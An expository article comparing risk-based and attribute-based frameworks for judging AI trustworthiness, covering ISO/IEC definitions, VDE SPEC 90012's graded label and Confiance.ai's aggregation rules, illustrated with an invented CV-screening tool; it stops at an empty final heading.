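# Risk-based and attribute-based ways of describing trustworthy AI systems

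## Two ways to say that an AI system is trustworthy

Companies that build AI systems, organisations that buy them and regulators who oversee them all need to describe how far people can rely on a system. Over the past decade they have written standards, checklists, labels, questionnaires and laws to do this. Most of these frameworks take a risk-based approach to trustworthiness, an attribute-based approach, or a combination of the two.

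An attribute-based framework assesses an AI system by its attributes, which are properties of the system, or of the way its makers built it, that count towards its trustworthiness. Common attributes include fairness, transparency and robustness (the ability to keep performing when conditions change). The assessor grades the system on each attribute in a list. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so the assessor needs indicators, which are observable things that stand for the attribute, such as the gap in error rates between two groups. A framework that produces a single result also needs an aggregation rule, such as an average or a maximum, to combine the grades.

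In a risk-based framework, the assessor identifies possible harms and who they would affect, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides whether to accept the risk, add a safeguard, or keep the system out of use. Mixed frameworks use attributes within a risk process, or use risk to decide which attributes a system must have.

Either way, whether a system is trustworthy depends on its application context, meaning the purpose, people and setting it is used for. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the example that doctors in intensive care need a detailed explanation of a prediction, while users of a spam filter mostly do not.

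### An invented example

Frameworks are easier to compare when they are applied to the same system. The example here is a hypothetical CV-screening tool that ranks 10,000 applications a year for one employer. It shortlists 20% of men and 14% of women. Its data documentation is complete, and its labour and energy records are exemplary. Its developers did no bias analysis, and recruiters rarely overrule it.

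A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is therefore 0.7 times a man's. That gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the men and women who applied may not have been equally qualified. A bias analysis might have shown whether there was discrimination.

An assessor with a list of attributes would find some excellent entries and an alarming blank under fairness. Whether the tool rates well overall depends on how the entries are combined, since an average lets good energy records make up for missing work on fairness. An assessor who starts from harm would begin with the women whom the tool rejects, and good energy records would not offset the harm to them. But this assessor has to think of those women first, and a list that includes "fairness" is a fairly reliable reminder.

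### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who uses a system, while trustworthiness is a quality of the system itself. The recruiters usually leave the rankings unchanged, which suggests that they trust the tool but is not evidence that the rankings are good.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", which fits the recruiters rather well. The acceptance may be explicit, even contractual, but it may also be unthinking, or unwilling where there is no alternative. The paper also proposes measuring trust by how little one party does to guard against another's failures, so recruiters who rarely overrule a ranking show a high level of trust in the system.

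Reinhardt (2022) points out in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* that a system can also be trustworthy without being trusted, because the other person still has to grant that trust. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some authors use "trustworthiness" for an objective attribute of a system and others for a user's perception of it. A survey that asks recruiters how trustworthy they find the tool measures their trust in it, even if it is titled a survey of trustworthiness.

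The definition of trustworthiness used here comes from *Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee for the field, wrote the definition by collecting contributions and distilling their common elements, which may be why it is so general. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a debate among philosophers about whether an AI system can be an object of trust at all. An advantage of the ISO/IEC definition for AI is that it requires evidence that a system meets expectations, without requiring the system to have motives or goodwill.

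The hardest requirement to meet in the definition is "verifiable", which ISO/IEC explain in the notes includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. If applicants expect the screening tool to treat men and women alike, its developers cannot demonstrate that it does without a bias analysis. Without one, the tool falls short on this point even if its rankings are fair.

The notes also make the choice of characteristics depend on the context. They give fifteen examples, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability, but fairness is not one of them. An assessor who mistook these examples for a complete list would have no heading under which to record the 20% and 14% figures.

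The definition does not favour either approach. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) distinguish a quality point of view, which maximises the chances of meeting stakeholders' expectations through good practice and clear metrics, from a risk point of view, which minimises the chances of failing to meet them by finding and mitigating potential problems. They think any attribute can generally be viewed either way. Maximising the probability of success is the same as minimising the probability of failure, but the two approaches differ once an assessor considers how bad each failure would be and who would suffer it.

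### Where the lists of attributes come from

The oldest of the three sources is dependability engineering, the study of how to build computers that keep working. A joint committee of two professional bodies began to settle its vocabulary in 1980, and the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues is a late product of that effort. They define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and break it down into five attributes:

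- availability: the system is ready to work when someone needs it
- reliability: it goes on working correctly over time
- safety: it causes no catastrophe for its users or its surroundings
- integrity: nothing changes it in ways it should not change
- maintainability: people can repair and modify it

Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Several difficulties of later AI frameworks already appear here. The authors treat the attributes as matters of degree, and some applications may not need all of them. Some attributes also conflict. For example, a machine that shuts down whenever safe operation is in doubt is safer but less available. The authors believed that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability.

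They also offer an alternative definition, which they use to decide whether a system is dependable. Under this definition, the system must avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Frequency and severity are the two components of risk, so the field on which attribute lists were modelled already used something close to a risk judgement to decide how much of an attribute was enough.

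Software quality standards are the second source. The ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE, contains a general model of software product quality. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, lists its eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. For AI, the standards committee kept all eight and added more specific items under four of them. The additions include robustness, transparency and "intervenability", an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm. The result is ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), or ISO/IEC 25059.

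Although that standard lists qualities, it addresses fairness as part of reducing risk. Fairness appears in a note to an item called "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which belongs to a second model, for quality in use. Natale's table places this item under freedom from risk. ISO/IEC also included an annex on how the risk-based and quality-based approaches relate.

Functional adaptability, one of the new items, is a system's ability to learn from data or from its own earlier results. More of it is generally better, but in some systems it makes bad outcomes more likely because the system reinforces its own uncertain decisions. The committee therefore warns against interpreting it on a simple scale from bad to good. In a screening tool that retrained itself on its own shortlists, for example, high adaptability could make poor selections more likely.

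CEN's *Software engineering* adds environmental sustainability to the list. It is the European version of a draft second edition on which voting closed on 12 March 2026. The invented tool's energy records would count in its favor on sustainability.

The third source is the AI principles that governments, companies and research bodies published between about 2016 and 2019. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) shows how these principles extended an existing list of properties. By Wing's account, two decades of work on trustworthy computing, including a 1999 report by the US National Academies and a 2002 memo from Bill Gates to Microsoft's staff, had defined "trustworthy" by six properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical collection and use of data, and ends the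 list with "others, yet to be identified". She phrases each property as a question, such as "Are the system outcomes unbiased?" for fairness. That question is hard to answer because there are many reasonable notions of fairness, and some are incompatible with each other.

Lists of principles for trustworthy AI agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) recounts that an expert group advising the European Commission settled on seven requirements in 2019. Reinhardt reviewed roughly 100 guidelines to find which principles they used to define trustworthy AI. Transparency, safety, fairness and accountability were among the many that came up often, but no single principle appeared in every guideline. She concludes that trustworthiness is in danger of becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good,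 and that the guidelines rarely discuss what to do when two good things conflict, as transparency and privacy do. In any framework that grades attributes, whoever chooses the list therefore decides part of the result in advance.

### Where the risk approach comes from

Safety engineers define safety in terms of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still carry some risk.

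The guide sets out a procedure:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and the misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
3. Identify each hazard at every stage, from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk to each affected group.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it, and repeat until it is.

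In this order, people come before any property of the product. ISO/IEC also tell drafters to distinguish the role of quality from that of safety, though they accept that a standard may need quality requirements for a product to meet its safety requirements consistently.

For the screening tool, the hazard is a ranking method that may place women too low. Every woman who applies is exposed to it. The hazardous event is a well-qualified woman being ranked below the cut-off. After that, the harm can be avoided only if a recruiter notices the mistake, so the risk estimate includes how rarely recruiters overrule the tool.

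The examples in Guide 51 are things like protective helmets and slip-resistant floor coverings. Under the guide's definition, a lost job interview is not a harm, because it doesn't injure anyone's health or damage property. Anyone applying the method to AI therefore has to widen the definition. From here on, harm means injury or damage to people, their rights or opportunities, property or the environment.

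General risk management defines risk differently. ISO 31000, the standard for organisations of every kind, defines it as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" (quoted in Kovalevsky, 2023, *Understanding ISO 31000*). Under a note to the same definition in ISO's risk vocabulary, which appears in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, the effect can be a positive or negative deviation from the expected. The standards bodies knew that this differed from the safety engineers' concept. BSI's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) describes an earlier edition of that vocabulary and refers readers with safety questions to Guide 51. ISO/IEC 23894, which Mattioli and colleagues cite as a final draft, applies risk management to AI.

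An employer that manages risk to its own objectives might list a lawsuit, bad publicity and the loss of good candidates. Unless fair treatment is itself one of those objectives, the harm to the rejected woman matters only to the extent that it also harms the employer. The widened safety definition includes the harm to her either way. Two frameworks can differ on this and both be called risk-based, so it is worth checking whose loss the assessor is estimating.

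### Valoggia's case against lists of goals

The most direct argument for preferring risk to attributes comes from privacy engineering. Philippe Valoggia, of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, made it in the magazine *ERCIM News* while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. EU data protection law obliges organisations to design products that protect people's rights and freedoms. Valoggia observes that engineers usually translate that duty into a list of goals such as confidentiality, integrity, transparency and autonomy. He objects that there is no well-established way to measure whether a team has reached these goals, and that nobody has specified how much each goal contributes to protecting people's rights.

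Valoggia's larger worry is that a list of goals leads each expert to specialise in one or two items. The experts then work in isolation and focus on satisfying a requirement rather than on the people it should protect. He saw the same thing beginning in AI, where separate research communities had formed around robustness and explainability.

The screening tool illustrates Valoggia's diagnosis. One person documented the data thoroughly and another kept exemplary energy records, but nobody was responsible for how the tool affected the women who applied. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence that this happens. Valoggia refers to field observations and the literature but gives no figures, so his diagnosis is best read as a plausible hypothesis.

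He proposes writing the requirements as risks to human rights. European law already has an instrument for this, the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation examines how its handling of personal data could affect people. He argues that risk would also give the different specialists a common object to work on. But he cautions that someone must first model the risk factors and how they relate, and that the assumption that risk makes specialists work together better "has to be verified". He planned to use privacy and ethics projects to test an assessment tool's reliability and its effect on collaboration.

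The doubt is reasonable, since an organisation can split up a risk register as easily as a list of attributes, with the lawyers taking one row and the security team the next. He also leaves out that lists help teams check for completeness. ISO/IEC offer the characteristics in the AI quality model partly so that a team can compare its own requirements with them and find what it forgot. A risk assessment has no such check built in, so it covers only the hazards that someone thought of.

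### Three tests of a framework

Arguments of this kind cannot show whether a framework works. Three tests can, and they apply to attribute-based, risk-based and mixed frameworks alike.

Assessor agreement is whether different assessors reach the same result on the same system. Two people who grade the screening tool for fairness from the same documents should give it the same grade. Since assessors will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that:

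$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the assessors agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a review of research on AI trustworthiness by Mehrotra and colleagues, three of the reviewers independently coded a quarter of the papers using a shared scheme, and their average kappa was 0.62. On a pass-or-fail judgement where chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that corresponds to agreeing on 81 cases in 100. Classifying papers is a different task from grading AI systems, but the figure is a reminder that trained readers of the same text disagree fairly often.

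Construct validity is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. A transparency score that rises with every page of documentation measures length, and the extra pages may not help a rejected applicant understand the decision. The problem is acute for trustworthiness because there is nothing to calibrate a score against. Mattioli and colleagues concede that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense of measurement science, which requires a reference quantity of the same kind, although one can place each of its attributes on some scale. Risk scores need the same scrutiny, because a "severity" rating that rises with the employer's legal bill does not measure how badly the decision affected the applicant.

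Scores have predictive validity if systems with better scores go on to cause less harm. If an assessor scored a hundred screening tools today, the high-scoring tools should wrongly reject fewer qualified people over the next few years than the low-scoring ones. This test matters most to anyone who buys or regulates a system based on its score, but it is also the hardest to carry out. It requires scoring many systems before they are used and having someone who does not know the scores count the harm afterwards. Assessors can agree on scores that do not predict harm. Every assessor would agree that the invented tool's data documentation is complete, but their agreement would not show whether the tool will wrongly reject the next woman who applies.

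## A graded label: the German specification VDE SPEC 90012

VDE SPEC 90012 is a nearly pure example of an attribute-based framework. VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, published it in April 2022 for AI products that need a particularly high level of trust. An assessor gives a system five grades, each from A to G, which the manufacturer can print on a label. The specification, formally titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), states that the description is "independent of the risk posed by the product" and sets no minimum grade. Companies, users and governments that want a minimum have to choose their own. According to the preface, manufacturers must still analyse and reduce the risks of anything they sell in Europe, so the grades supplement a risk analysis rather than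 replace it.

The drafting group included Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV Süd, along with researchers from several German universities. VDE's procedure for such documents does not require all stakeholders to take part, and the group published no draft before the final version. The specification therefore carries less authority than a full consensus standard.

### An energy label with a risk matrix beside it

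The AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary group led by VDE and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed the label in 2020 in *From Principles to Practice*. It looks like the energy-efficiency label on a household appliance, with a letter grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

The letter grades describe the system regardless of its use. In the group's example, software that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend gets the same grades whether a parole board relies on it or someone uses it to plan a prisoner's reintegration after release.

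The system's use is assessed separately, with a risk matrix that the group took from the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig. One axis is how badly the system could harm people or society. The other is how much the affected people depend on its decision. They depend on it less if a human checks the decision, or if they can switch to another system or challenge the result. An application's position on the matrix puts it in one of five classes. Class 0 needs no rating, and in class 4 regulators should prohibit AI. In classes 1 to 3, regulators would demand minimum grades, for example at least a B for every value in class 2.

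The group decided against calculating the intensity of harm as damage multiplied by probability. They argued that, under this formula, leaving the house without an umbrella before a storm would be as risky as a nuclear accident.

On this matrix, the invented screening tool would score fairly high for dependence, because applicants to this employer cannot choose a different tool and recruiters rarely correct it. VDE's specification contains the label but not the matrix, although the AI Ethics Impact Group wrote that only the two together can determine whether a system is ethical in a given situation.

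### From values down to observables

The specification has four layers, whose initials give the method its name, VCIO. "Value" is the specification's term for an attribute, such as fairness. Criteria define what would fulfil or violate the value. Indicators are questions that help the assessor find out whether a system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, each with a grade.

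For the screening tool, one criterion under fairness is "assuring fairness during development". One of its indicators is whether anyone has analysed the data for harmful, unintended biases. The best answer is a public datasheet that gives the sources examined, the methods used and the reasons for the measures taken. The worst answer is "No", which earns a G.

| Value | Criteria | Number of indicators |
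|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data; documentation of the system; intelligibility; access | 12 |
| Accountability | Record-keeping over the life cycle; liability and feedback; human oversight | 11 |
| Privacy | Lawful data processing; protection of personal data; consent and information | 8 |
| Fairness | Fairness during development; working and supply chain conditions; ecological sustainability | 12 |
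| Reliability | Robustness by design; robustness in operation | 10 |

Nobody can deduce a lower layer from the one above it. The AI Ethics Impact Group shows why with the philosopher Christoph Hubig's example of a lake. The value is water quality, and its two criteria are that the water is good to drink and that it supports the food chain of the fish. The phosphate level is an indicator for both, but people who drink from the lake want less phosphate, while the fish do better with more. An assessor can't tell whether a low reading deserves an A or a G until someone decides whether the lake is for drinking or for fish.

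The specification has a similar conflict between two of its values. A system whose dataset contains no personal data automatically gets an A for protecting personal data. But the screening tool's developers need to know which applicants are women to find out whether it ranks women too low. Removing personal details from the CVs helps the privacy grade but can make the bias analysis harder.

Most of the observables describe what developers did and documented, and few describe how the system behaves. None of the twelve fairness indicators covers the results of a fairness measurement. Developers could earn an A without closing the gap between the shortlisting rates of 20% and 14%, provided they recorded the rates, explained what they had done about them and published the explanation. The 2020 draft was stricter. Its best answer to the question about bias in training data was that "demographic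 parity" and two related measures "are ensured". Demographic parity means equal selection rates, which the screening tool does not have. In the 2022 text, such measures appear only as examples of metrics a developer might track.

The specification grades human oversight similarly. For systems in which a person can intervene in each decision, the best answer to one question requires records of both the system's proposal and the human's decision. Those records would show that recruiters rarely overrule the tool, but the grade doesn't depend on what they show. A manufacturer also gets the best grade on the risk indicator, which falls under reliability, for documenting every risk and telling customers about it, however large the risks are.

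A grade named "fairness" mostly measures how carefully the developers worked, which is a problem of construct validity. Careful work may well make a system fairer, but that needs to be tested. The AI Ethics Impact Group itself warned that judging processes alone could encourage "fig leaf behaviour" from companies with large compliance departments, and wanted to combine process requirements with requirements on the system.

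### The scoring rule

To turn the answers into grades, the assessor works upwards from the indicators:

1. Choose the observable that fits each indicator, and convert its letter to a number: A is 0, B is 1, C is 2, D is 3, E is 4, F is 5 and G is 6. If parts of the system differ, for example because it uses two datasets, take the worse answer.
2. Leave out any skippable indicator that does not apply, and do not count it in the average.
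3. Check for a negative anchor, which is an indicator that the system must satisfy at least partly. If it has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation for that criterion stops.
4. Check for a positive anchor, which is an indicator that is enough by itself. If it has an A, the whole criterion gets an A.
5. If neither anchor settles the matter, average the scores of the indicators and round to a whole number. That is the criterion's score.
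6. Average the scores of the criteria under each value in the same way, and convert the result back to a letter.

The formula in the last two steps is the same:

$$S = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}\right)$$

Here the $s$ are the scores one layer down, and $n is the number of scores that apply. In Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B. They say to round "to the next integer", so it is not entirely clear whether 0.33 becomes 0 or 1. The examples below use ordinary rounding.

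The label grades each of the five values separately and doesn't combine them into an overall grade, so good reliability can't hide poor privacy. Within a value, though, a good result on any criterion can make up for a poor result on any other.

### How the screening tool gets a C for fairness

Suppose the developers of the screening tool did none of the work in the seven indicators for fairness during development. They defined no affected groups, chose no fairness metric and never analysed the data for bias. That criterion gets a G. The labour records are exemplary, so working and supply chain conditions get an A. The energy records are exemplary too, and if the company also recycles its electronic waste properly, ecological sustainability gets another A. The value's score is

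$$\frac{6 + 0 + 0}{3} = 2$$

which is a C. Renewable electricity and well-treated data labellers have raised the fairness grade of a tool that nobody has checked for bias against women.

The anchors do not prevent this, because they apply one level too low. A negative anchor can force the rating for fairness during development down to a G, which it already has, but it cannot lower the rating for the fairness value. At that level, Hauschke and Hildebrandt write, "negative or positive anchor criteria do not exist". Their tables label only one indicator, the one on anonymity of data, as a positive anchor, and none as a negative anchor.

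A milder lapse can leave the value's grade unchanged. If the developers omitted the bias analysis but did everything else perfectly, the criterion's average would be 6/7, or about 0.86, which rounds to a B. The value would then average 0.33 and get an A. The rule permits this combination, but it is unlikely because a team that tracks fairness metrics would normally look at its data.

| What the developers neglected | Fairness during development | Fairness value |
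|---|---|---|
| All seven indicators | G | C |
| Only the bias analysis | B | A |
| Only the bias analysis, if it were a negative anchor | G | C |

Marking the bias analysis as a negative anchor would therefore help, but the rating could still be a C. Privacy has the same weakness. Its first criterion is a single question, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The only possible grades are A for yes and G for no. An organisation that breaks the law could still get a C for privacy if it had an A on the other two criteria.

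The AI Ethics Impact Group had considered averaging in 2020 and advised against it. It compared averaging to school marks, where a B in one test offsets a D in another. It preferred the way authorities rate water, where a bad phosphate level lowers the overall rating however good the salt level is. Under such a rule, each grade for a value sets minimum requirements for the parts that make up that value. The group left the exact minimums to negotiation, but under the strictest version, in which a value's grade can be no higher than that of its worst part, the screening tool would get a G. The group had also kept environmental sustainability as a separate value, so the energy records could not have affected the grade for justice.

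Both documents assume that the parts are equally important. The group added that each part is necessary, and concluded that none could substitute for another. Hauschke and Hildebrandt cite equal importance as the reason to take an average, but it does not justify one. The four wheels of a car are equally important, and three good ones do not make up for a missing fourth. The group conceded that minimum requirements give a manufacturer little reason to improve one indicator once another has fixed the grade, and suggested adding a plus sign for extra effort. The next section describes alternatives to both averages and minimums.

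### What speaks for a label without risk

Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project at VDE, defends the specification in Strehlitz's *Trust in AI* (2022). He says its purpose is to make qualities such as fairness and transparency measurable. He stresses that it does not prescribe how fair or transparent a system must be, because that depends on the application and on political decisions. A company that wants software for credit applications can compare products' transparency grades, and lawmakers can require a certain grade for a certain purpose. Developers can see what they would have to do to move from an E to an A.

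The method also takes far less work than assessing every use separately. A manufacturer can grade a product once, before knowing who will buy it. This is useful for general office software, whose manufacturer could hardly foresee every use. A supplier can grade a component so that the company that builds it into a product doesn't have to check it again.

The defence is strongest when buyers look at the criteria behind the five letters. Two products can both have a C for fairness even if one has a C on all three criteria and the other has a G on bias and an A on the other two. An employer who required at least a C for fairness would accept both, but one who required at least a C for fairness during development would reject the screening tool. The specification lets buyers set such a minimum, but they first have to work out which failures would matter most in their own use, and to whom. This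 leaves the risk assessment to the buyer, and a small employer may be worse at it than the manufacturer.

*Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025), by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives a different argument for grading attributes. In its example, a hiring system filters out a person because of gender, but that person had already lost interest in the job. The decision makes no difference to them, but it is still unjust, and a method that counts only bad consequences would miss the injustice. One could reply that the same bias will harm the next applicant who does want the job, so a risk assessment of the whole system would probably find it. The example still shows that a system can wrong someone without harming them.

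### The 2025 extension

Martin and colleagues extended VCIO by adding a layer of principles between values and criteria, because they think values such as justice are too abstract for developers to act on. They also reconsidered anchors, suggesting that a D might already be unacceptable for some indicators and that a failure might need to lower the grade for the entire value.

Martin and colleagues tried this on two cases with invented findings, a robot that searches for radiological hazards and an app that swaps faces in photographs. The robot detects 95% of people in a danger zone but only 50% of people of colour. They argue that this failure should count against the whole value of justice, since the robot's errors can cost lives. The app works less well on darker skin, but they think some people could reasonably let the other criteria offset that failure, as long as the poor grade remained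 visible.

If an assessor extended the anchor in this way for the screening tool, the tool's fairness grade would fall from C to G. But the two cases differ only in what is at stake, so the assessor has to judge the possible harm before knowing how to add up the scores. Martin and colleagues accept this and conclude that users of the model must reconsider the anchors for each system and each intended use. Doing so corrects the scoring, but the label no longer stays the same in every context.

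### Use and testing so far

Publishing the scale did not immediately lead to certification. In February 2023, ten months after Hallensleben's project published its specification, the state of Hesse and VDE opened a testing centre in Frankfurt. Companies could demonstrate the quality of their AI there, according to VDE's *Artificial intelligence put to test* (2023). Hallensleben, quoted in VDE dialog's *VDE and State of Hesse open AI Quality & Testing Hub*, said there were still no recognised criteria for AI quality and no standards to certify against.

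VDE now offers the specification free of charge and separately advertises independent audits by the testing centre, which end in a seal of quality. It also sells advice on complying with the EU's AI Act, which begins with determining the system's risk class.

The specification's main successor is a voluntary German standard for low-risk AI, which the government-funded project MISSION KI published in November 2025. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other German catalogues. It keeps the four layers but shortens the scale to A to D. Before grading anything, the assessor considers how the system will be used, much as the 2020 report recommended, and decides how much protection that use needs on each point. Where the need is high, the system must get an A on that criterion, and the result is a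 pass or a fail. The standard is not meant for the screening tool, because the AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, but under its rule good energy records could not make up for a poor grade on bias.

VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names start-ups and public purchasers among the intended users, and VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies help with the evaluation. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases yet.

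Neither Hauschke and Hildebrandt nor Martin and colleagues report a test of assessor agreement or predictive validity. Agreement would probably vary considerably between indicators. Two assessors should easily agree on whether a data centre runs on at least 80% renewable energy. They might well disagree about whether users understand a system "with no effort" or "with little effort", which separates an A from a B on one of the oversight questions. Who does the grading also matters, because a manufacturer benefits from a better grade. The AI Ethics Impact Group's initial idea was to let manufacturers declare grades E to G themselves and to require an independent assessment for D and above.

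## Confiance.ai: combining many attributes into one score

VDE SPEC 90012 averages its grades, so good energy records can make up for a missing bias analysis. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical industrial systems, treated the choice of aggregation rule as a separate problem. It ran from 2021 to September 2024 with funding from the state investment plan France 2030, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. Participants included the defence and aerospace company Thales, the car-parts maker Valeo and several public laboratories.

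The programme's method comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options that are better in some respects and worse in others. Mattioli and colleagues described four steps in 2023:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and the most specific attributes at the leaves.
2. Choose a measure for each leaf.
3. Convert each measure to a scale of satisfaction from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the system satisfies it completely).
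4. Combine the results into one score.

### The tree and its measures

The tree has four main branches. Technology covers attributes such as accuracy, robustness and security, and interaction covers usability and explainability. Ethics includes fairness, privacy and care for the environment. The last branch deals with outside parties such as auditors and certifiers. Some attributes belong on more than one branch. Explainability, for example, matters for both ethics and interaction. Mattioli and colleagues say the programme made an "arbitrary choice" in such cases. The choice can affect the score because, if all branches have equal weight, an attribute on a branch with two leaves counts for twice as much as one on a branch with four.

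Some of the measures are simple. The completeness of a dataset, for example, is the share of its entries that are not missing. Others have expert judgement built into them, such as this one for whether data are still up to date:

$$\text{timeliness} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{\text{shelf life}}\right)^{s}$$

Experts choose the shelf life and the exponent $s$, which sets how sharply the score falls as the data get older. If the screening tool was trained on two-year-old CVs and the experts gave them a shelf life of five years, timeliness would be 0.6 with $s = 1$ but 0.36 with $s = 2$. Explainability is even harder to score, because it has no agreed scale and people have to judge the quality of the explanations.

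### A common scale

Mattioli and colleagues write the last two steps as one formula:

$$u(x) = F\big(u_1(x_1), \dots, u_n(x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the measured value of attribute $i$, the function $u_i$ converts it to a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, and $F$ combines the $n$ scores into an overall score, also between 0 and 1. $F$ has to meet three conditions:

- If every score is 0, the result is 0.
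- If every score is 1, the result is 1.
- If one system scores at least as high as another on every attribute, its result is at least as high too.

These conditions rule out very little. An average, a minimum and even a maximum all meet them.

The conversion in step 3 matters as much as the choice of $F$. The screening tool's ratio of 0.7 between women's and men's shortlisting rates still needs converting, even though it already lies between 0 and 1, because stakeholders aren't necessarily 70% satisfied with it. They might regard any ratio below 0.8 as almost worthless. An average also makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in satisfaction.

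To build such a scale, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, a procedure by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick. Stakeholders compare two levels of performance at a time and rate how much more attractive the better one is, choosing from no difference, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme. Software then checks the answers for contradictions and finds a numerical scale that fits them, so stakeholders don't have to supply numbers themselves. The employer might call the step from a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 "strong" and the step from 0.9 to 1 "weak". Women who apply might well call both "extreme", which would produce a different scale, so someone still has to decide which group to ask.

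### Weighted sum, minimum and Choquet integral

Suppose accuracy and robustness are equally important. System A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for robustness, while system B scores 0.7 for both.

| Rule | System A (0.9 and 0.5) | System B (0.7 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Choquet integral | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The weighted sum is the most common rule. It treats each attribute's contribution as independent of the others, which Mattioli and colleagues call "a major limitation" because criteria often interact. For instance, robustness is worth little without accuracy, because a robust but inaccurate system gives the same wrong answers in all conditions.

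Taking the minimum avoids this problem because only the worst score counts. But the other scores have no effect, so system A scores no higher than a system with 0.5 for both attributes.

The Choquet integral, which goes back to work by the French mathematician Gustave Choquet in the 1950s, gives a weight to every combination of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. In the example, accuracy alone has a weight of 0.3, robustness alone has 0.3, and the two together have 1. The remaining 0.4 is a reward for being good at both. System A reaches at least 0.5 on both attributes, so that part of its score gets the full weight. Its accuracy then rises another 0.4 with no matching rise in robustness, and that part gets a weight of only 0.3:

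$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

With more attributes, the assessor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each rise by the weight of the set of attributes that get that far:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(u_{(i)} - u_{(i-1)}\right) w\left(A_{(i)}\right), \qquad u_{(0)} = 0$$

Here $u_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score, $A_{(i)}$ is the set of attributes from that one upwards, and $w$ is the weight of the set.

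The weights can also express overlap. If two attributes largely measure the same thing, each might have a weight of 0.8 on its own, so that a system does not get credit twice for one strength. With two attributes, the Choquet integral becomes a weighted sum if the separate weights add up to 1, and it becomes the minimum if both weights are 0.

With six attributes, this flexibility requires weights for 62 combinations, compared with six weights for a weighted sum. Few stakeholders could say with confidence how much robustness, privacy and usability are worth together when the other attributes are poor. Analysts often simplify by considering interactions only between pairs of attributes.

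### The screening tool's score

Suppose the screening tool scores 0.1 for fairness and gets full marks for data documentation and for its labour and energy records, while a rival tool scores 0.6 for all three. Suppose also that the Choquet weight is 0.3 for documentation and labour and energy records together, without fairness. All these numbers are invented.

| Tool | Fairness | Documentation | Labour and energy | Weighted sum, equal weights | Minimum | Choquet integral |
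|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An employer using the weighted sum would buy the screening tool, while one using either of the other rules would buy the rival. The Choquet result depends heavily on the weight of 0.3. If stakeholders instead gave a weight of 0 to every combination without fairness, the overall score could never exceed the fairness score, and the screening tool would get 0.10.

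No choice of $F$ can correct a mistake in the tree. If the developers left fairness out of it, perhaps because they had no bias analysis, the screening tool would score 1.00 under all three rules.

### What followed the 2023 paper

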